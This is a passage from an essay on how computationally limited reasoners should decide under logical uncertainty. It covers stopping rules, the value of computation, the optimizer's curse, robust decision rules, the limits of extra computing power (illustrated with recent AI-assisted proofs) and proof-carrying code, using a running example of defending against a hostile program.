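To use the bound, a reasoner needs an estimate of R. West proposes basing this estimate on the sizes of past revisions. Suppose successive considerations have moved an estimate by 40, 20, 10 and 5. If the revisions keep halving, the squares of the remaining ones add up to about 8.3, and a lead of 10 has at most an 8% chance of reversal. If ten revisions of 20 remain instead, R is 4,000 and the bound is 98%.

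West expects revisions to shrink because people tend to consider what seems most important first. For example, someone choosing between two research projects thinks early about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project a friend would find cooler. The friend's opinion could matter most, perhaps because the friend becomes an influential politician, but West counts that as missing information about the world, not a failure to think.

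DiGiovanni would object earlier in the argument, where the bound assumes a single estimate v. If the specialised defence's expected value is only a range from 20 to 80, its lead over the general defence could be anywhere from −35 to 25, so the reasoner does not know which action has the higher expected value. The rule against drift does not determine which value in that range to use, because any of them could satisfy the rule as a starting estimate.

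West replies that the overlooked considerations in such arguments often follow from facts people already have, so the problem is unfinished computation. West also thinks that people who have thought deeply about a question rarely miss a decisive consideration when they had all the facts needed to find it. West says the evidence for this is partly anecdotal, and it mostly concerns charitable giving.

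In chess, a naive player may think that taking a pawn with a bishop is the best move until they notice that a knight is pinned (unable to move safely), which makes the capture a blunder. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, decides when to stop searching partly by how often its preferred move has changed. In one search that West describes, the preferred move changed on the 16th round and back on the 18th. The engine stopped on the 20th, when the same move had ranked first for three rounds.

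Pedro Afonso objected that this works because the positions resemble those in the many games used to train modern engines, and that engines can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West answered that the inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that the estimate of R depends on the case. West also suggested testing how well engines play with different stopping rules. If they played well only with a finely tuned rule, the analogy would be weaker.

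The objection is more serious for the defender. A chess program can compare its early judgements with deeper searches and finished games, but a defender facing the first hostile program of a new kind has no such record. If the program's designer hid the main attack behind a long calculation, the defender's largest revision would come last, after a long run of small revisions had made R look small.

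### The value of another computation

Even with a good estimate of R, a reasoner needs to know whether further thought is worth its cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision problem of its own. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is

the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing optimally − the expected cost of all that computing.

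The reasoner stops when no computation has a positive value. Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, report that Russell and Wefald used this idea to control search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

The words "continuing optimally" are necessary because a computation may be useless by itself. Suppose S is false if and only if the hostile program's code contains both of two features, X and Y, and the defender gives each an independent probability of 0.4. Its credence in S is then 0.84. If it checks only for X and finds it, its credence falls to 0.6, which still favours the specialised defence. If it does not find X, S is certain. The defender makes the same choice either way, so the check has no value by itself.

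But a plan to check for X, and then for Y if X is found, would have a 0.16 probability of revealing that S is false. The defender would then gain 55 by switching to the general defence, so the plan is worth 0.16 × 55 = 8.8 before subtracting anything for the checks. It needs 1.4 checks on average, so it is worthwhile if each check lowers the payoff by less than about 6.3. A defender that valued one computation at a time would not have run the first check.

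Limits on computation can also make a fact valuable even if the fact reveals nothing about the question itself. Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) describes a secret worth $1 million in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. The first 20 digits carry no information about the secret. But for someone with time for only 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts, knowing them raises the expected gain from about 95 cents to a guaranteed $1 million.

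In another of their examples, a person wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass unless the number is easy. Expected value can recommend passing, even though passing resembles the caution of a robust rule. If the person has a credence of 0.5 that the number is prime, either answer is worth nothing on average, so passing for $1 is better. But if the number is chosen at random from those below 2⁴⁰, about 4% of which are prime, answering "not prime" is worth about $925 on average.

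The rules lead to different choices when the person leans one way without much confidence. At a credence of 0.6 that the number is prime, saying "prime" has an expected value of $200. Someone with a credal set from 0.45 to 0.75 would pass under maximin, because the expected value of saying "prime" could be as low as −$100.

### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation takes computation. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 whether expected utility theory could allow for the effort of thinking without paradox, and Hacking replied with his personally possible worlds. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example of the regress that worried economists. An agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. It could first calculate whether the number is prime, but then it has to choose a method.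 It might buy a book of algorithms to help it choose, but first it has to decide whether the book is worth buying.

Lipman adds each of these options to the model and proves that the process ends, although it may take infinitely many stages. It ends with a set of options that already includes every way the agent could improve its view of those options. The stages are part of the economist's description of the agent's situation, so the agent does not have to work through them. Lipman assumes that it takes whichever option it perceives as best. Its perceptions may be badly wrong, so the theorem shows that the idea of choosing a decision procedure is consistent, but not that the agent will choose a good one.

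Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that such models describe the problems of bounded agents, because each level is harder to solve than the last and further levels soon add little benefit. He also cites Philippe Mongin's discouraging result about a different way of ending the regress. In Mongin's model, a solution exists only if the deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world.

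Thorstad judges an agent's choice of action separately from its choice of how to deliberate, and from any further levels of choice. It can therefore be rational to use a quick procedure that sometimes produces an irrational action. For example, a traveller may save effort by booking the first hotel room that costs under $150 and is within five miles of a conference, even though this rule could make them reject an excellent $100 room six miles away. By the same reasoning, a robust rule could be a good procedure for the defender even if it sometimes picked the defence with the lower expected value.

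However the regress ends, the reasoner stops with some probabilities it has not examined. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this in their theory, which assumes that an agent can assign a probability to claims such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps". They suggest that an agent might start with a set of probability distributions, narrow the set as it computes, and use maximin expected value if it must choose before the set is down to one distribution. They offer this as a direction for research and do not show that such an agent would do better than one that picked a distribution from the set.

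### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

One practical argument for caution about unexamined estimates is that the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose a reasoner compares ten plans that are each worth 55. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 15 too high on average, so the best-looking plan will seem worth about 70. With 1,000 plans, the highest estimate will be about 32 too high on average, and with a million, about 49.

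James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect weakens as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than they first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate is 0.85 too high on average if the options are equally good and 0.54 too high if their true values are 1 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the second case because of a simulation error.

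*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the errors are equally large, the plan with the highest estimate may still be the best pick. The reasoner goes wrong when it compares that plan with an option whose value it knows more accurately. If a safe alternative were worth exactly 60, the reasoner would usually reject it for a plan that it estimated at 70 but that was worth only 55.

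Unequal errors cause the same problem. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half, which titotal called speculative. The charity with the highest estimate was a speculative one 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities and choosing the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives.

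A third method did better still. It uses Smith and Winkler's correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the reasoner expected before evaluating the option:

corrected estimate = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior average,

where a = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²). Both spreads are standard deviations. In the simulation a was 0.8 for the ordinary charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity had to look four times as good to compete. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the reasoner still maximises expected value.

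A cautious rule might instead subtract two standard deviations of error from each estimate. In this invented example, the plans' true values have a prior mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Plan | Estimate | Spread of errors | Corrected estimate | Estimate minus two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Well tested | 60 | 10 | 58 | 40 |

The cautious rule picks the well-tested plan and loses 2 on average. But if the true values had a standard deviation of only 10, the corrected estimates would be about 53 and 55, and the cautious rule would be right. The Bayesian correction therefore depends on the standard deviation of the true values, which the reasoner may not know. As titotal notes, evaluators seldom learn the true values, so they have trouble telling real differences from errors. If errors are correlated, the formula corrects too much.

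The optimizer's curse is therefore a good reason not to take estimates at face value, and it applies equally to unfinished calculations and noisy data. It favours a robust rule over a Bayesian correction only if the reasoner knows too little about the spreads to make the correction. Even then, the rule's margin of two standard deviations needs a justification, and the reasoner must still know how large its errors usually are.

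### The best program for a limited machine

A program could shrink its estimates, subtract a margin or trust its first answer, and a designer could compare these programs by their results. Russell and Subramanian define rationality for limited machines this way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected value across a given set of environments. That expected value includes the effects of time spent thinking, such as a missed deadline.

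They contrast this with seeking the best action, which may be impossible to find in time, and with seeking the best sequence of computations for each decision, which is often harder than the decision itself. In one of their examples, a machine has three procedures with quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine scores nothing if no procedure has finished by then. Running only the best procedure scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running only the middle one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

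The program with the highest expected value may itself use a robust rule. Suppose a defender faces a long series of hostile programs. A quick analysis gives S a credence of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.6 in the rest, but S is true in only 85% of the first group and 50% of the second. Recalibrating the credences would fix this, but would use computation worth 2 points per case.

| Program | Average result |
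|---|---|
| Trust the credence and maximise expected value | 67.5 |
| Recalibrate, then maximise expected value | 68 |
| Treat each credence as a range of 0.2 either way and use maximin | 70 |

The maximin program builds the specialised defence in the first group, where its lowest expected value is 70, and the general defence in the second, where the specialised defence could be worth as little as 40. Both choices are right for the true frequencies, and the program makes them without recalibrating. With a wider range of 0.4 either way, it would always build the general defence and average 55. A program that subtracted 0.1 from every credence and then maximised expected value would average 70, the same as the maximin program with its original range.

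A reasoner can use expected value to compare programs and still use maximin to choose a defence. The comparison requires a probability distribution over environments, which a designer may have for a common family of hostile programs but not for a hostile program that is the first of its kind. Bounded inductive rationality needs no such distribution because it requires only good results over an endless series of choices, so it does not help with a single choice. Russell and Subramanian define both average-case and worst-case versions of a looser standard, so a designer comparing programs may again have to choose between expected value and robustness.

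They show how much extra computing speed robustness requires when the deadline is uncertain. A machine that does not know how long it has can run a series of programs, each the best for a deadline twice as long as the one before. In the three-procedure example, the series running on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program a designer could build knowing the true odds of each deadline, whatever those odds are. A reasoner with computing power to spare can sometimes use it to get a guarantee of this kind instead of estimating a probability.

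### What Wald's theorem leaves open

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem that seems to support maximising expected value. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that if there are finitely many states and options, and the reasoner can choose among the options at random, every undominated choice maximises expected value for some prior.

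Suppose the defender also has a third defence, worth 70 if S is true and 30 if it is false. Neither of the original defences dominates it, but choosing the specialised defence with probability 0.4 and the general defence otherwise gives an expected payoff of 73 if S is true and 33 if it is false, which is better in both cases. As the theorem implies, no credence in S makes the third defence the best choice. It comes closest at a credence of 0.55, where its expected payoff is 52 and that of each original defence is 55.

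In the original example, maximin chooses the general defence, which is undominated and has the highest expected value at any credence in S up to 0.55. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell whether the defender used maximin or maximised expected value with a low credence in S. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but it does not show that the defender should start from a prior, or from which one. It is compatible with using a robust rule, because maximin can be described as expected value with a pessimistic prior.

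The theorem has more force against someone who applies maximin to one decision at a time. Suppose the 50–50 urn in Ellsberg's experiment pays $99 and the unknown urn pays $100, and a bettor may place one bet on red and one on black, both on the same draw. A bettor who applies maximin to each bet separately picks the 50–50 urn both times, because its expected payoff is $49.50 and the unknown urn's could be $0. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the bettor collects $99. Placing both bets on the unknown urn would have paid $100 for certain. A bettor who applied maximin to the two bets together would choose the unknown urn for both, but a reasoner that makes many connected decisions may be unable to plan them all together.

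Logical uncertainty also makes it unclear which states to count. The code determines whether S is true, so only one state is logically possible. If only that state counts, the wrong defence is dominated, but a bounded reasoner doesn't know which one that is. To use the theorem, it must also count the states it has not yet ruled out, as Hacking proposed. If it leaves out a possibility that matters, an option that looks undominated may still be a poor one.

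### When every model is an approximation

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for decision makers who have one model and suspect that it is slightly wrong. The decision maker considers every distribution p, not just the model's distribution q, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

value of an action = the lowest value, over all p, of (expected value under p + θ × distance of p from q).

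The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how hard it is to mistake one distribution for another. A large θ represents high trust in the model and brings the rule close to expected value. A small θ makes it focus on the worst payoff that the model allows. The general defence is always worth 55, so only the value of the specialised defence changes. If the model's credence in S is 0.6, the results are:

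| θ | Credence in S that gives the lowest value | Value of the specialised defence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 36.6 | General |
| 245 | 0.50 | 55.0 | Either |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 58.8 | Specialised |

At θ = 245, for instance, lowering the credence to 0.5 reduces the expected value to 50, and the penalty adds back about 5.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to a decision maker who has several models and regards all of them as simplifications. The penalty then depends on the distance from the nearest model. If the decision maker rules out any departure from the models, the rule becomes maximin over the set. The paper also gives axioms about a person's preferences that lead to a criterion of this kind.

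This rule suits a bounded reasoner better than ordinary maximin does in one respect, because it gives weight to the reasoner's best estimate without treating it as exact. But the reasoner must also justify its choice of θ. Hansen and Sargent suggest considering only alternatives that would be hard to tell apart from the model with the available data. A defender facing one new program has little data for this test, unlike an economist with decades of statistics.

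The rule also does not protect against outcomes that the model leaves out. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome to which the model gives zero probability, so the rule excludes such distributions. If the hostile program can defeat both defences by a route the defender has never thought of, the calculation will omit that route whatever the value of θ.

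### The cost of finding the worst case

A reasoner that lacks the computing power to find a good probability may turn to a robust rule, but the rule needs computation too. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results show that this computation can be a serious obstacle even in fairly simple learning problems. In chess, for example, minimax search assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply, so a program that uses it needs no probabilities for the opponent's moves. Russell and Subramanian point out that a program could in principle search every line of play to the end and choose the best minimax move, but it would lose on time.

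Estimating an average can be much easier than finding a minimum. Suppose a plan's payoff depends on which of a million cases is the real one, and all payoffs are between 0 and 100. A random sample of 1,000 cases gives the average with a standard error of at most about 1.6. If only one case is disastrous, the sample has a 99.9% chance of missing it. To apply maximin, the reasoner would have to check every case or find a proof that covers them all.

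Sometimes such a proof is easy. The general defence is worth 55 whatever the hostile program does, so the defender can establish its worst case without tracing any code. Under maximin, it can reject the specialised defence as soon as it knows of one possibility it hasn't ruled out in which that defence is worth less than 55. A robust rule saves computation when, as here, one option has a known guarantee and the others have an obvious weakness. If every option needs a long search for its worst case, the defender has to stop that search early too, and its estimate of the minimum may be no easier to justify than a probability.

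## How much uncertainty more computing power would remove

With more computing power, the defender could trace more of the hostile program or check more cases before it had to stop. A trillion times more computation would settle some kinds of questions but barely help with others, and a few forecasts would remain impossible even with unlimited computation.

### Searches without a shortcut

Trying every combination of n yes-or-no variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰. If a reasoner could only just search 80 variables, a trillion times more computation would let it search 120. The gain is larger for problems with better methods:

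| Steps for a problem of size n | What a trillion times more computation adds |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (exhaustive search) | 40 variables |
| 1.618ⁿ (the 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT) | 57 variables |
| 2^(n/2) (quantum search) | 80 variables |
| n³ | Problems 10,000 times larger |
| n | Problems a trillion times larger |

Exhaustive search removes very little uncertainty until it is nearly finished. Suppose one of 2¹⁰⁰ keys opens an encrypted file, and a reasoner has time to try 2⁸⁰ of them. It has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key, and if it fails, the untried keys are still equally likely. With a trillion times more computation, it could try every key. But if the file's owner had chosen a 150-bit key, the extra computation would only raise the chance of success from about 1 in 10²¹ to 1 in a billion.

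Adding 40 bits to a key takes the owner almost no extra effort and cancels a trillionfold gain in the searcher's computing power. An attacker who hides a plan this way can therefore stay ahead of a defender that relies on brute force. If the owner chose the key at random, the defender still has a precise credence in each key, because it has no reason to favour any untried key over another.

### Forecasts of chaotic systems

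In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/d) after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, so

forecast horizon = d × log₂(E / e).

If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 40 days (2 × log₂(1,000,000)). A second millionfold improvement adds only another 40 days.

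Most of this uncertainty is empirical, because forecasters mainly lack measurements. A forecaster who knew the exact starting state could extend the forecast by two days by carrying one more binary digit for each variable, which makes the calculation only slightly longer. Computation does limit how finely forecasters can model the air. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and the model usually needs time steps half as long, so it takes 16 times as much computation. A trillion times more computation would allow a grid about 1,000 times finer, but filling it in would take far more measurements than anyone has.

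Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that even perfect measurements might not improve weather forecasts much, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large ones. Suppose measuring eddies down to half the previous size adds one day to the forecast, and each further halving adds 60% as much as the one before. Endless halvings would then add 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 days in total.

Meteorologists have usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful "hindcasts", or forecasts of past weather, to at least 33 days. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error against what later happened. This shows that good starting conditions exist, but nobody could have found them that way in advance. The result may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is,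 because it relies on machine-learning weather models. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

A forecaster who cannot predict the weather on a particular day can often justify a probability. If 30 of 1,000 model runs from slightly different starting states produce a severe storm, the forecaster can give the storm a credence of 3%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. More computation would allow more runs and better estimates of very rare events, but it would not correct a mistake that all the runs share.

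### Physical systems that compute

Some systems would be unpredictable even to a reasoner with perfect measurements. In the early 1990s the physicist Cristopher Moore asked whether a moving fluid could carry out computations. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical example of one that can, a steady flow of a frictionless fluid on a three-dimensional sphere. A particle's starting point encodes a program and its input, and the particle reaches a certain region only if the program halts. By Turing's theorem, no program can determine for every starting point whether the particle will get there.

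*Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) distinguishes this problem from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic flow fail because the forecaster does not know the exact starting point, whereas here the forecaster knows both the exact starting point and the equations but cannot work out where they eventually lead.

There are reasons to doubt that ordinary hazards behave like this. Cardona and colleagues chose the geometry of their sphere to suit the flow, rather than taking it from nature. Similar flows exist in ordinary flat space, but *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) notes that they have infinite energy. Friction also limits the computation. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) follows one of the constructed flows under the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The flow dies away, so a particle travels a limited distance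 and simulates only finitely many steps of the program. A faster initial flow allows more steps, but still finitely many. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) describes flows with friction that can simulate any program, but again on spaces with a special geometry.

Noise is probably a bigger obstacle. The flow on the sphere stores the program's data in the exact position of a particle, so a disturbance of one part in 2¹⁰⁰ would corrupt everything stored beyond roughly the hundredth binary digit. Moore conjectured that a large class of smooth systems in a bounded space cannot simulate every program if the encoding has to be reasonable. Turing's theorem also concerns unlimited time, whereas a flood planner wants to know about the next 50 years.

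Digital computers, however, do run arbitrary programs, because engineers design them to correct small errors before they build up. Hazards that consist of software can therefore be as hard to predict as any computation.

### Rivals of similar power

More computation may also fail to help predict an opponent who reasons equally well. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other from their moves, whatever learning rule they use.

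A version of the game matching pennies illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 from Alice if they differ. Each player's payoffs also include small amounts that the other does not know. Suppose Alice gets an extra 10 cents whenever she shows heads. If q is the probability that Bob shows heads, her expected payoff in dollars is 2q − 0.9 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only when q is exactly 0.475. At any other value, one move pays her more on average.

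If Bob could predict that move, he would show the other side. Alice could then predict his move and change hers. They can both predict correctly only if each randomises at the odds that make the other indifferent between heads and tails, which for Bob means showing heads 47.5% of the time. But some forecasts keep going badly wrong, because Bob does not know about Alice's 10 cents and has no reason to randomise unless he is exactly indifferent himself.

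The players in this theorem are already perfectly rational, so more computing power would not help them, though knowing the rival's payoffs or reading its code might. A player can also manage without predicting the rival. If Alice chooses by tossing a fair coin, she averages 5 cents a round whatever Bob does, and no other strategy guarantees her more. This is the maximin choice, which game theorists recommend here because the players' interests are almost exactly opposed. It has less support where both sides could lose, as in a nuclear war.

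Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed in 2016 how rational players could predict each other if they had an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A player can ask the oracle whether a program's probability of printing 1 is above some number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any ordinary predictor would be wrong about this program. The oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the probability exactly 1/2, so both answers are allowed.

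With a reflective oracle, Leike and his coauthors could define a set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They considered players who repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their credence in it, and act on it for a while. They proved that such players end up close to an equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy. But no program can do everything a reflective oracle does. A program can approximate the oracle's answers and keep revising them, but it cannot always tell when an answer is final, so the solution does not carry over to a superintelligence running on physical computers.

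A reasoner that is much more powerful than its rival, and has a copy of the rival's code, can simulate the rival by running that code. This advantage depends on relative power, so if both sides get a trillion times more computation, neither becomes better able to simulate the other.

### Questions that yielded to better ideas

The Riemann hypothesis was long a standard example of logical uncertainty. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how evenly the primes are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. David Platt and Tim Trudgian used computers to check more than 12 trillion of these zeros, and all were on the line. Checking a trillion times as many would still have left infinitely many unchecked.

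Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on November 20, 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

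In August there had been little sign that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was close, even though an unreleased Claude model had just raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* says the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

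*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a weaker result that an OpenAI model proved in October. It limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes are below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly √x. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the October result allows an error of about 10²¹ and the November proof an error of about 10¹², so better ideas made the bound a billion times tighter in under two months.

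The October result was part of a release covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. The model had solved special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000, though they suspect that the result about primes cost far more. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that Claude produced only 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) in finding its core algorithm. These questions had stayed open mostly because an idea was missing, and nobody had known how little computation it would take to find one.

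So decades of failed attempts are weak evidence that a question is beyond a superintelligence. However, most of the 4,000 problems remained open. Some may need only more effort, since most of October's results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes this contrast from Quanta Magazine. Other problems may have no proof short enough for any physical reasoner to find.

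### From theorems to hazards

The proofs are also limited evidence about hazard forecasting, because mathematicians had already stated the problems exactly. A forecaster has to choose a model and measure its inputs, and may then lack the computing power to run the model.

A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down does not tell an engineer how air will flow over a particular wing. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the equations can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the proof relies on a contrived outside force unlike anything in nature, and that three mathematicians soon proved the method cannot work without one. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

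The fluid experts Kovac interviewed for *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* expected little immediate change, partly because engineers already treat the equations as approximations. One of them, Justin Beroz, said that a new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of that time and money goes to physical prototypes and wind tunnels because simulations are not good enough. Much of the uncertainty these tests resolve is logical, since engineers know the equations and the wing's shape but find the calculation too hard. More computation or better algorithms could replace some of the tests.

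In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to emerge once people understood the ideas. A proof can also have little immediate value if people were already acting as if the theorem were true. Leech and colleagues note that the October result on primes removes randomness from some algorithms, but that the randomized versions were already fast.

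Catastrophic hazards differ in which obstacle matters most:

| Hazard | Main obstacle to forecasting it | What much more computation would do |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid impact this century | Too few observations | Little, compared with better telescopes |
| A severe storm in a given place months ahead | Chaos and imprecise measurements | Improve the odds, but not fix the date |
| The failure of a widely used encryption method | Nobody knows whether a shortcut exists | Little by brute force, a great deal if it led to a shortcut |
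| An epidemic from an engineered virus | Unmeasured biology and human choices | Perhaps a lot for the biology, less for the choices |
| A war between equal powers | Each side reacts to what it expects of the other | Little, if both sides have it |
| An attack by a hostile program | The code may be too long to trace | A great deal, unless its designer planned for it |

The uncertainty in the asteroid case was mostly empirical. In early 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and within days further observations brought it close to zero. Once astronomers had the data, calculating the orbit was easy. In the encryption case the uncertainty is mostly logical, because the method is public but it is unclear what follows from it. A reasoner could be sure that brute force will fail and still find it hard to justify a credence that no shortcut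 exists.

### Choosing what is easy to check

A reasoner that cannot answer a hard question can sometimes choose an action whose value does not depend on the answer. For example, a town built on high ground does not need a flood forecast. The general defence is such an action, because it is worth 55 whatever the hostile program does.

Alpöge's proof shows how much easier checking can be than finding. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, without anyone having to understand the argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have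 been proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The defender could use the same gap by refusing to run any program that comes without a proof that it never touches the mail server. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in 1996. The program's author has to find the proof, and the defender only has to check it. Hiding what the program will do behind a long calculation doesn't help the author, because the defender doesn't try to predict it. However, the defender also turns away useful, harmless programs that nobody has proved safe.

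Proofs about software have taken a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the core of an operating system correct had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, for under 10,000 lines of code. They also had to keep the design simple enough to verify. AI may be reducing the work required. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes using AI to put a famously complex proof into a form that a computer can check, though the proof concerns mathematics rather than engineering.

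In an invented example, an efficient design is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not. Checking it would subtract 60 from its value. A simple design is worth 70, and checking it subtracts 5, leaving 65.

| Credence that the efficient design is safe | Efficient, unchecked | Efficient, if checking costs 60 | Efficient, if checking costs 5 | Simple, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89 | 40 | 95 | 65 |
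| 0.95 | 45 | 38 | 93 | 65 |

The middle columns assume that the reasoner builds the simple design if the check fails. When checking reduces the value of the outcome by 60, a reasoner with credence 0.99 who maximises expected value builds the efficient design unchecked, while one who uses maximin with a credal set from 0.95 to 0.99 builds the simple design. If checking reduced the value by only 5, the reasoner would check the efficient design first under either rule. A smaller loss from checking can therefore remove a disagreement between the rules without settling which is right.

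A proof covers only what its formal statement covers. When OpenAI released its results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A proof that a program never accesses the mail server would not rule out an attack that tricks an employee into opening that server. Nobody has a complete formal description of a virus or a storm on which to base a proof, so a designer has to rely on wide safety margins and physical tests.

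Waiting for proof has risks. A reasoner that took only verified actions would sometimes fail to stop a preventable hazard, even though it had not verified that inaction was safe. A rival that skipped the checks could also act sooner. Rivals can use verification to become more predictable to each other, for instance by sharing code that provably never attacks first, but sharing code also gives the other side a chance to find and exploit weaknesses.
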